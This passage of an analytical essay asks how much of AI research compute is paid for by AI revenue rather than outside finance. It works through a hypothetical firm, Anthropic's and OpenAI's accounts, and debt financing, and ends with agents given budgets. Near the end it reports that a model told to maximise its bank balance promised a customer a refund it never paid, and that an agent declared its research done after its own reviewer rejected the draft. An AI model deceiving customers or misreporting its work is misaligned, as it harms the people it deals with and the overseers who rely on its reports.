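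People could clearly refuse, because the lenders did. Now that the lenders have left, they no longer have any control over the research that Tarn pays for from sales. Tarn's directors could still cut that research, its customers could stop buying, and the cloud company could stop renting it chips. If Tarn had owned its chips and covered the running costs from sales, the lenders could only have stopped it from expanding. Their power depended on how much of the research would stop without their money.

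The answers don't settle whether to count borrowing as part of the loop. Even if it is left out because it isn't research, Tarn's progress may still depend on it. Lenders' ability to refuse is a reason to include it, but doesn't make the research any less automated.

### Three kinds of claim

Tarn's announcement was vague about money. "Fully automated AI research" could have meant any of these:

| Claim | Assumption about money | When Tarn's lenders leave |
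|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research on fixed compute | Someone keeps paying for the present chips | The assumption fails, because Tarn can't pay the rent |
| AI does all the research while others keep paying | Outside finance continues, and usually grows | AI still does the research, but the promised progress is unlikely |
| AI does all the research and also finances itself | AI revenue covers the research compute | The claim was already false, because sales covered only a quarter |

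Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If a company's agents do all the research and its models improve rapidly while its compute triples, it has evidence for automated research funded by others, but it hasn't shown what would happen on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which a company randomly varies the research labour and compute it gives its teams, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

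Continued funding doesn't guarantee acceleration. Fist and colleagues think full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the present rate, because of limited compute or diminishing returns to research. Investors might then be paying for more and more compute just to maintain that rate.

The claim that AI finances itself is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that sales cover the costs or that AI obtains the money. With $90 billion in sales, Tarn could pay for all its research compute while its human directors still approved every dollar. An AI treasurer, on the other hand, might be very good at borrowing for a company that never made a profit.

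## How much of the new compute AI revenue pays for

A company's accounts can show, at least roughly, whether its sales cover its research compute. In 2026, Anthropic's sales pay for most or all of its current research compute, while OpenAI's probably pay for little or none. These two companies, the largest AI start-ups, rent most of their chips from cloud companies. By one forecast, the largest of those cloud companies will spend more this year and next than all their businesses bring in.

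### Calculating the self-funded share

This formula gives the self-funded share:

self-funded share = (AI revenue − cost of serving customers − other running costs) ÷ research compute

For Tarn this is (30 − 15 − 5) ÷ 40, or 25%. If the result is negative, sales don't cover the costs of the rest of the business, so the share of research compute they pay for is zero.

The formula is hard to use as it stands, because published accounts seldom separate research compute from compute for customers. They do show the operating result, which is revenue minus all the costs of the business, including research. A little algebra gives the same share in another form:

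self-funded share = 1 + (operating result ÷ research compute)

Tarn makes an operating loss of $30 billion, so its share is 1 − 30/40, again 25%. A company that breaks even has a share of 100% however it divides its chips. The division affects the share much more when the loss is large than when the company is near breaking even.

To measure a real company:

1. Take the revenue it recorded over a past quarter or year, and leave out income it would have had without its AI products.
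2. Take costs from the same period, and leave out promises to spend later.
3. Estimate what part of its compute went to research, as a range.
4. Calculate the share at both ends of the range.
5. If the company rents its chips, find out how the owner paid for them and whether the owner is also an investor.

The definition counts researchers' pay as a running cost that sales must cover first, but that pay could reasonably go in the research budget instead. If $4 billion of Tarn's $5 billion in staff and other costs belongs to research, sales cover (30 − 15 − 1) ÷ 44, or 32%, of the larger budget. The choice changes the percentage but never moves a company from one side of 100% to the other.

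### How much of the compute goes to research

According to Cunningham and colleagues, how AI companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference is one of the biggest unknowns they could resolve by publishing data. For now there are only estimates, such as Epoch AI's estimate of a near-even split between research and customers at OpenAI in 2025.

A rough estimate is also possible for Anthropic. *Private Company Research Note*, one person's compilation of numbers about the company, puts its 2025 training spend at $4.1 billion for all models. This source is weak, but the figure is worth comparing with Anthropic's total compute bill for the year, which has to be pieced together from two other sources. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, gives the ratio of compute costs to revenue for the first quarter and the growth in compute costs from the second quarter of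 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a ratio for the fourth quarter.

| Quarter of 2025 | Compute ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | $2.51 for each dollar of revenue, on revenue of $376 million |
| Second | 1.4 | A quarter of the $5.6 billion spent a year later |
| Third | 1.4 to 3.0 | Assumed to lie between the quarters on either side |
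| Fourth | 3.0 | Revenue of about $2.1 billion, equal to roughly two thirds of compute costs |
| **Year** | **6.7 to 8.3** | |

On these figures, training took 50% to 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. That share has probably fallen since, because revenue has grown much faster than compute and serving new customers takes chips. A range of 30% to 70% for 2026 allows for this probable decline and for the weakness of the source.

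Denain and Wu put final training runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The figure is dated, but it helps in reading company statements. If Tarn also spent a tenth of its $40 billion research compute budget on final runs, they would cost $4 billion, and the $10 billion it has left from sales would be more than enough to pay for them. Tarn could then truthfully say that revenue covers the cost of training its models, even though investors pay for three quarters of its research compute.

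Research agents are a newer use of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million of AI over 250 working days. The true total could be much higher if a few people run very large numbers of agents, since the median wouldn't reflect their usage. OpenAI's cost could also be much lower, since list prices are what customers pay. But $600 million is under 1% of OpenAI's yearly costs at their latest rate, so the agents that individual researchers use are probably still a small part of research compute.

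### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, and an amendment filed a week later contain the most complete financial accounts of any independent AI developer. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months.

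Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, which leaves out pay in shares and some other non-cash charges. This figure is useful for tracing where the cash came from. The unadjusted result is a stricter test of whether sales cover costs, because it includes pay in shares. Staff who accept shares in place of salary are in effect investing in the company. The table assumes that the compute expense covers both research and serving customers.

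| Part of compute used for research | Research compute ($ billion) | Share, all costs counted | Share, adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 74% | 160% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 85% | 136% |
| 70% | 6.3 | 89% | 126% |

So sales covered at least about three quarters of Anthropic's research compute, and all of it if only cash costs count. As recently as the first half of 2025, the company lost $2.1 billion on operations and spent about $2.3 billion on compute, so its sales would have paid for some research only if research had used more than nine tenths of that compute. Over the following year, revenue grew fourteenfold while compute costs grew a little under fourfold. Tarn's share, by contrast, stayed at a quarter because its sales and costs grew together.

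The share can fall again just as easily. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, but its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of $1.4 billion. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted profit margin also fell, from 19% to 15%, and that lower prices and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters.

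The headline net loss is a poor guide to how much new compute a company's revenue pays for. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but Parekh traces $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no money changes hands. If half of compute goes to research, using the net loss in the formula would give a self-funded share of about minus 1,700%. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the same kind of charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion Anthropic lost in 2025.

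### Money raised and money promised

Anthropic took in $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026, about twelve times what it spent on compute, which is odd if sales nearly pay for research. It has spent very little of the money on chips so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments lower, at $122 billion. By either figure, Anthropic has used less than $20 billion of its investors' money, net of what it earned.

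By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is a hundred times its compute expense for the first half of the year, but the payments are spread over decades. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), nearly half of the total falls before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. About $213.8 billion of the total is in arrangements that include termination rights or depend on conditions that may not be met.

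The twelve-month figure allows a rough look ahead. Suppose that:

- revenue stays at the third quarter's pace, or $67.8 billion a year;
- costs other than compute stay at the second quarter's level, about $20 billion a year;
- the whole $69.8 billion pays for compute, half of it for research.

Sales would then leave 67.8 − 20.0 − 34.9 = $12.9 billion for research compute costing $34.9 billion, a self-funded share of 37%. To get back to 100%, revenue would have to average $89.8 billion a year, about a third above the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, so it may well get there. The calculation understates the self-funded share in that some of the payments are probably for equipment that will last for years, but overstates it in that costs other than compute will probably rise.

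Much of the benefit of investors' money comes before it is spent, because it helps AI companies secure contracts for future compute. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, twice the payments due within a year. A cloud company that has to build a data centre years ahead would presumably not sign such contracts with a customer that had only its sales to offer. The self-funded share covers only compute that a company has already used, so it is best read alongside the company's commitments for the next year.

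Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half, but Tully says it is moving towards buying chips for data centres that other companies run. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its operating result will include only about $2 billion of that cost each year, though it pays the full $10 billion at the start. The self-funded share would then overstate how much of the cash spent in the year of purchase was covered by revenue.

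### OpenAI and annualised revenue

OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, and its figures come from press reports. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% higher than in the second quarter of 2026. The adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

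OpenAI's revenue of $10.0 billion and loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this was research compute, but if all of it was, sales covered 10.0 ÷ 20.9, or 48%, of it. The true share must be lower, because OpenAI also has to pay staff and serve more than 100 million paying users. Sales pay for research compute only if money is left after these other costs, which requires research compute to be larger than the loss, or more than 52% of all costs. If OpenAI still divides its compute about evenly between research and other uses, research compute can't be more than half of its costs, and sales pay for none of it.

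*Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 38% for that year, and an even split again gives zero. The limit rose to about 40% in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third. Investors still cover the gap. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, enough for nearly three years of losses at the third quarter's rate if the losses were all cash and stopped growing.

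Reports often use annualised revenue instead of recorded revenue. A company calculates it by scaling up a recent month or so of revenue to a full year. This shows investors how fast the company is selling now, but not how much it earned over the period in which it incurred its costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The next table applies the formula to the third quarter using each version of the revenue figure. It generously assumes that research compute was 60% of costs, or $12.5 billion.

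| Revenue figure used | Revenue per quarter ($ billion) | Apparent loss ($ billion) | Apparent self-funded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion annualised, given to investors first | 17.5 | 3.4 | 73% |
| $50 billion annualised, reported in October | 12.5 | 8.4 | 33% |
| $10 billion recorded | 10.0 | 10.9 | 13% |

Every row uses the same costs. In a fast-growing company, annualised revenue will nearly always be higher than recorded revenue, and the mistake is to compare it with costs from an earlier, slower period.

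Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. That rate is consistent with the revenue the two companies recorded, which was $18.3 billion in the second quarter, or $73 billion a year, and $27.0 billion in the third, or $108 billion a year. But the companies did not have $100 billion to spend on chips in July. They recorded about $45 billion from April to September, and they spent most of that on serving customers and running their businesses.

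Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under the first method, or $80 of revenue under the second. Either way, it has $80 left, so the self-funded share is the same. But the difference distorts a simple comparison of $17 billion with $10 billion, and it slightly shifts the upper limit calculated for OpenAI, which depends on total revenue and total costs.

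### Who paid for the data centres

A developer that rents compute can have a self-funded share of 100% even if someone else borrowed to build everything it uses. Suppose a cloud company spends $50 billion on a data centre and rents it to a developer for $13 billion a year over five years. If the developer's customers cover the rent, its accounts show research paying for itself from the first year, even though the cloud company needed $50 billion before it received any rent.

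This example also shows how easy it is to count spending twice. Adding the developer's rent to the cloud company's capital expenditure gives $63 billion in the first year and $115 billion over five years, for one data centre that cost $50 billion. The overlap is large in practice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI infrastructure spending that year at about $420 billion for a group of companies that includes Microsoft. A total that included both figures would count many of the same chips twice, once as OpenAI's rent and once as Microsoft's investment. Revenue can be double-counted too, because a subscriber's payment to OpenAI becomes Microsoft's income when OpenAI pays its rent. Using figures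 only for developers, or only for data centre owners, avoids the problem.

The owners of the compute spend much more. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, about double the year before, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue is about a ninth of the 2026 figure. That ratio doesn't measure how much of the spending their revenue pays for, because the buildings and chips will last for several years and also serve the cloud companies' own products and many other customers.

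Not all of the increase in spending buys more computing power. TrendForce expects spending on AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but the number shipped to grow by only about 36%, so the average price would rise by roughly 40%. Part of that price increase pays for more powerful machines, and the rest reflects shortages, especially of memory. Some of the growth in capital expenditure is also advance payments to secure supply. Converting dollars into compute at last year's prices will therefore overestimate how much compute these companies are adding.

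In August 2026, the rating agency Standard and Poor's forecast that the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027. The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 (2026) reported the forecast in *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*. The agency expects free operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029. The companies are covering the shortfall with debt, share sales, leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own an asset and carry the debt for it.

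These companies' cash includes profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. If the total is too little to pay for what they are building, AI income alone falls further short, provided that their other businesses bring in cash on balance. The forecast might be wrong, and Standard and Poor's itself sees 2028 as a likely turning point, when revenue growth should speed up and capital expenditure slow down. But for now, the cloud companies rely on outside finance for their part of the economic feedback loop.

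In better years the profits of other businesses can hide this. Suppose the cloud company in the example has $60 billion in cash from advertising and shopping and $15 billion from AI. It can pay for its $50 billion data centre with money to spare, and its chief executive may well say that the company funds AI out of its own earnings. But AI has paid for only 30% of the building, because only the $15 billion would disappear if the company withdrew its AI products.

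That test can be hard to apply. A social network that uses AI to choose its advertisements would lose some advertising income without it, but only the company could estimate how much. Revenue from advertisements inside a chatbot is all AI revenue, because without the chatbot there would be nowhere to show them. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it put their annualised revenue at $1 billion. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are harder to judge than OpenAI or Anthropic because their parent companies' results mix AI income with other income, so an outsider can't calculate a self-funded share for either.

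### Amazon's investment in Anthropic

Some suppliers invest in the developers that rent from them, and part of the money comes back as rent. In April 2026, according to InterCapital, Amazon committed to buy a further $25 billion of Anthropic shares, $5 billion of it up front. The same month, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology.

Amazon pays Anthropic the first $5 billion in exchange for shares. If Anthropic spends that money renting Amazon's chips, Amazon records $5 billion of cloud revenue and has its cash back, minus the cost of running the chips. Anthropic has had $5 billion worth of compute, none of it paid for by its own customers.

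This does not distort Anthropic's self-funded share, because money from selling shares is not revenue. The error appears at Amazon, where $5 billion of new revenue from an AI company looks like evidence that demand for AI is paying for data centres. The correction is to subtract what Amazon invested in Anthropic from what Anthropic paid Amazon, and count only the remainder as money from elsewhere.

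If Amazon invests the full $25 billion and all of it returns as rent, Amazon's own money will cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's $100 billion commitment. The other $75 billion or more has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Amazon's investment is still outside finance, since it pays for the use of real chips and Amazon loses money if its shares in Anthropic fall. As a supplier, Amazon also has an extra reason to keep investing, because the investment supports its own sales.

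The same money can also appear in several announcements. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). This is quite possibly the same $5 billion from April. If so, adding up the press releases would count Amazon's $5 billion twice.

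Customers' money also passes through Amazon. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a hospital buys Claude, Anthropic's model, on Amazon's marketplace, it pays Amazon, which passes most of the money to Anthropic. Anthropic may then pay that money back to Amazon as rent. The $5 billion takes a similar route, but the hospital's payment is new money from a customer, so it counts fully as AI revenue.

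To separate the two, an outsider needs to know how much Anthropic pays each cloud company and how much it earns through each. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the prospectus gives neither figure, and they want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more disclosure. Without those figures, an outsider can tell from the deal's terms only that Amazon's own investment could cover between none and about a quarter of Anthropic's commitment.

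## Who decides on the money, and how much of that AI does

Lenders, chip suppliers, cloud companies and shareholders all had to agree before Anthropic could count on the compute it has ordered. People appear to have made all the important decisions, although AI can already do much of the preparation and has begun to spend small budgets by itself.

### One order for chips

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would put $50 billion into computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI has traced the financing of one large part, a lease of Google's AI chips (TPUs). The systems draw more than a gigawatt of power and needed $34.5 billion of debt. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, which buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent.

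| Decision | Who decides | Time involved | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Anthropic's managers | Looks one to two years ahead | To order for the most hopeful forecast |
| Budget and lease | Managers and directors | Commits the company to five years of rent | The lease, until they sign it |
| Selling shares | The company and its investors | Repeated funding rounds | The company can refuse to sell, and investors to buy |
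| Lending | Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and banks | Still recruiting lenders six months after the announcement; payments then spread over more than a year | To lend, or to lend without a guarantee |
| Guaranteeing the debt | Broadcom, which helps produce the chips | Exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays | To give the guarantee |
| Dividing the compute | Research managers and, indirectly, customers | Continual | Chips for a particular team or experiment |

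Directors would normally have to approve a commitment of this size. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of the directors after the planned share sale. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz points out that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The company's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A supplier that holds only these shares can't vote against a budget, so its influence has to come from contracts.

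Under those contracts, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends on milestones for computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The published versions black out the targets. Sometimes the company itself holds off on raising money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the faster AI looks likely to improve itself, the stronger the case for delaying a public share sale, as Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

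At the end of May 2026, Apollo and Blackstone were still bringing other investors into the TPU deal, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). The Paypers reports that it closed at about $35 billion. The terms reflect the lenders' caution. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and the largest part of that $30 billion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Lenders of the last $4.5 billion, which Broadcom's promise doesn't cover, wanted 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $660 million a year. Part of that difference compensates the unprotected lenders for being repaid last, so Broadcom's promise alone is worth less than $660 million a year.

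The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so there is always equipment to seize if something goes wrong. Since they have already committed the full amount, their chance to refuse came mostly during the negotiations. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom, a supplier, could decide what happened to the chips by taking over the lease or arranging for the racks to be sold.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic under a separate agreement worth up to $42 billion. Instead of paying rent on certain equipment in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. This would give it more time to pay if its sales were disappointing. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At those rates, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to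 $1.56 billion or $1.90 billion in five years.

Once the chips are running, managers divide them among teams, but they only partly control how many are available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It uses the other half for research and makes a $50 billion profit. If fewer customers come, the spare chips go to research and the company may lose money, while if more come, profits rise and research gets fewer chips.

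Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That leaves at least $6.5 billion of its compute expense for research and other uses, such as free accounts, so research probably took more than half of the total.

### Ordering before the revenue is known

Amodei says it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a developer that waited for its customers' money before ordering would always be that far behind. The financing also requires an early commitment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The owners of the buildings and chips can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay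 rent, and many of them would have nothing to borrow against if it waited to sign until its sales were certain.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Even if it all arrived within a year, it would cover only about 15% of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes over the twelve months from the end of September.

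Some of Anthropic's own commitments are flexible too. InterCapital describes a contract for Anthropic to buy $1.25 billion of compute a month from SpaceX until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, but it could also lose the chips in 90 days.

Ordering compute early pays off when sales grow faster than expected. Anthropic says this is why compute took a much smaller share of its revenue in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

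Amodei described the opposite case on the podcast. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fivefold growth would produce only $250 billion by the same date. He therefore bought less compute than tenfold growth would justify, accepting that he might have to turn customers away. He also suspected that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet", though as their rival he is not a neutral judge.

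### A year's delay

Suppose Tarn makes such an error. Its managers expect sales to double each year, from $30 billion this year to $120 billion in the third year, and they order $100 billion of compute for that third year. By then, serving customers still takes half of revenue, and staff and other costs have grown to $10 billion. But every sale comes a year later than expected, so third-year sales are only $60 billion.

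The middle column of the table assumes that Tarn must pay for all the compute it ordered. In the last column, Tarn can cancel $60 billion of the order on 90 days' notice and gives that notice on the first day of the year. It still pays for the notice period, about a quarter of the year, which comes to $15 billion.

| Third year ($ billion) | As planned | Late, nothing cancelled | Late, part cancelled |
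|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Compute for serving customers | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Research compute | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| Staff and other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | +10 | −50 | −5 |

If Tarn can't cancel, it has far more research compute than it planned and no way to pay for it. If investors lend it the missing $50 billion, the delay could even speed up its research. If they refuse, Tarn may go bankrupt with the best models it has ever had, perhaps a few months before the sales arrive. If Tarn can cancel, it avoids nine tenths of the loss, but after the first quarter its research compute runs at only $10 billion a year, 25% of the plan.

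The faster a company expects to grow, the more a year's delay costs it. Tarn expected its sales to double, so the delay left it with half the sales it had planned for. A company that expected tenfold growth would have a tenth. If an investor releases money only when revenue reaches a target, as Google can with Anthropic, late sales may also delay the funding that would have covered the shortfall.

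The Congressional Research Service notes that investment booms around important new technologies, from British railways in the 1840s to the internet in the 1990s, often ended in market corrections. Investors can be right about the technology and still lose money because they invested too early.

So far Anthropic has erred in the other direction, by ordering too little compute. On Amodei's tenfold path, annualised revenue would have been about $42 billion in mid-August 2026, but recorded revenue in the third quarter ran at $68 billion a year. That is why the company needed so much short-notice capacity that quarter. A developer in this position could instead limit use or make new customers wait, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Amodei had accepted the risk of running short, which loses a company some profit, because ordering far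 too much compute could destroy the company.

### What agents do with a budget

Giving an AI agent a research budget is the closest researchers have come to testing whether AI could divide up compute sensibly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days and $3,000. The money covered running the model, and separate credits covered the chips for experiments. The papers' authors helped set the budgets and later graded the results. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any point.

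Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. By Buntz's figures, one agent spent $1,130 and the other $1,235, so both left more than half of the money unspent even though their own automated reviewer never accepted a draft. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The researchers then repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to test hypotheses before it began to scale up a promising one, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

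Human graders rejected the two main papers, objecting mostly to the choice of data and experiments, so more spending would probably not have changed the result. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. At a company, an agent with this habit would give too many chips to the first idea that seemed to work, which could be worse than underspending.

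Three runs on two questions are not much evidence, and the newest models may well do better. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the tests. But Kirgis and colleagues cite another case of unused budget, a test of model training in which people had to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. That weakness may be easy to fix with a reminder.

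METR (2026) proposes measuring how well agents turn money into research results by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an agent could find the first 1% for $500 and the second for $1,000, but needed $6,000 for the third, a company would get more for its money by giving small budgets to the agent and large ones to people. An agent's horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how much money to let it spend alone.

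Other tests have put agents in charge of small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 in a newer version lasting a simulated year. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and among other things it promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

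In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures did much better, and the shop rarely had a losing week. A second AI agent acted as chief executive in that phase and decided on requests for leniency towards customers. It refused more than a hundred and approved about eight times as many.

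### Preparing, deciding and owning

Financial work at a company is mostly preparation, such as reading filings, building forecasts and comparing offers. AI was already useful for this in 2025, though not reliable. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 537 questions like those financial analysts answer from company filings, and the best model got 46.8% right. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 61% on the same kind of test, and several newer generations of models have come out since.

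Companies use AI for such work despite the errors. Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated in 2025 that Claude had made its staff about 20% more productive, equivalent to 213,000 hours of work. Its portfolio managers used Claude to query data and analyse companies' earnings calls. Anthropic published the estimate to promote its product, and the estimate measures time saved, not whether the fund invested better. OpenAI said in the same year that its finance team uses an agent to extract contract terms for staff to review. People still made the decisions in both cases.

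An AI system can also make decisions itself, within limits someone else sets. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did this whenever they chose an experiment, and so did Claude when it set prices in the shop. Investment firms do it with much more money. In 2024, the hedge fund company Bridgewater opened a fund with about $2 billion that bases its investment decisions mainly on machine learning. The clients chose the fund and can withdraw their money, and Bridgewater's staff oversee the system.

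Owning the money, by contrast, depends more on law than on ability. The owner bears the losses and can change the limits or withdraw the funds. An AI system currently can't own shares or owe a debt, however good its judgement. Ownership can also change hands without any change in what AI does. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill in the US Congress that would move half the shares of certain AI companies into a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats.

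In a deal like the TPU lease, AI could plausibly have prepared nearly everything, from the demand forecast to a comparison of lenders' offers. It could also have made some decisions under a mandate, such as accepting any loan below a given interest rate or releasing each payment when the racks arrived. Forecasting demand two years ahead is harder to hand over to AI, because too few such forecasts have been checked against actual demand to show whether AI makes them better than Amodei does. AI companies don't appear to have published how much of their financing work AI already does.

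### Approval that always follows the advice

Suppose an AI treasurer at Tarn proposes a hundred purchases of compute in a year, and the directors approve every one. The directors still constrain what Tarn buys, even if anyone who had seen the proposals could have predicted the approvals, because they could have refused and Tarn would then not have bought the chips.

The record of approvals fits either view. Perhaps the directors would reject any purchase above $10 billion, and the treasurer has learned never to propose one. Their power to refuse would then affect what the treasurer proposes, even though they never use it. Something similar probably happened in the TPU deal. The lenders agreed to it, but by then most of the debt had a guarantee and the rest paid 8.5%, presumably because the arrangers knew what lenders would reject. Alternatively, Tarn's directors may approve every proposal,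 even one that would ruin the company.

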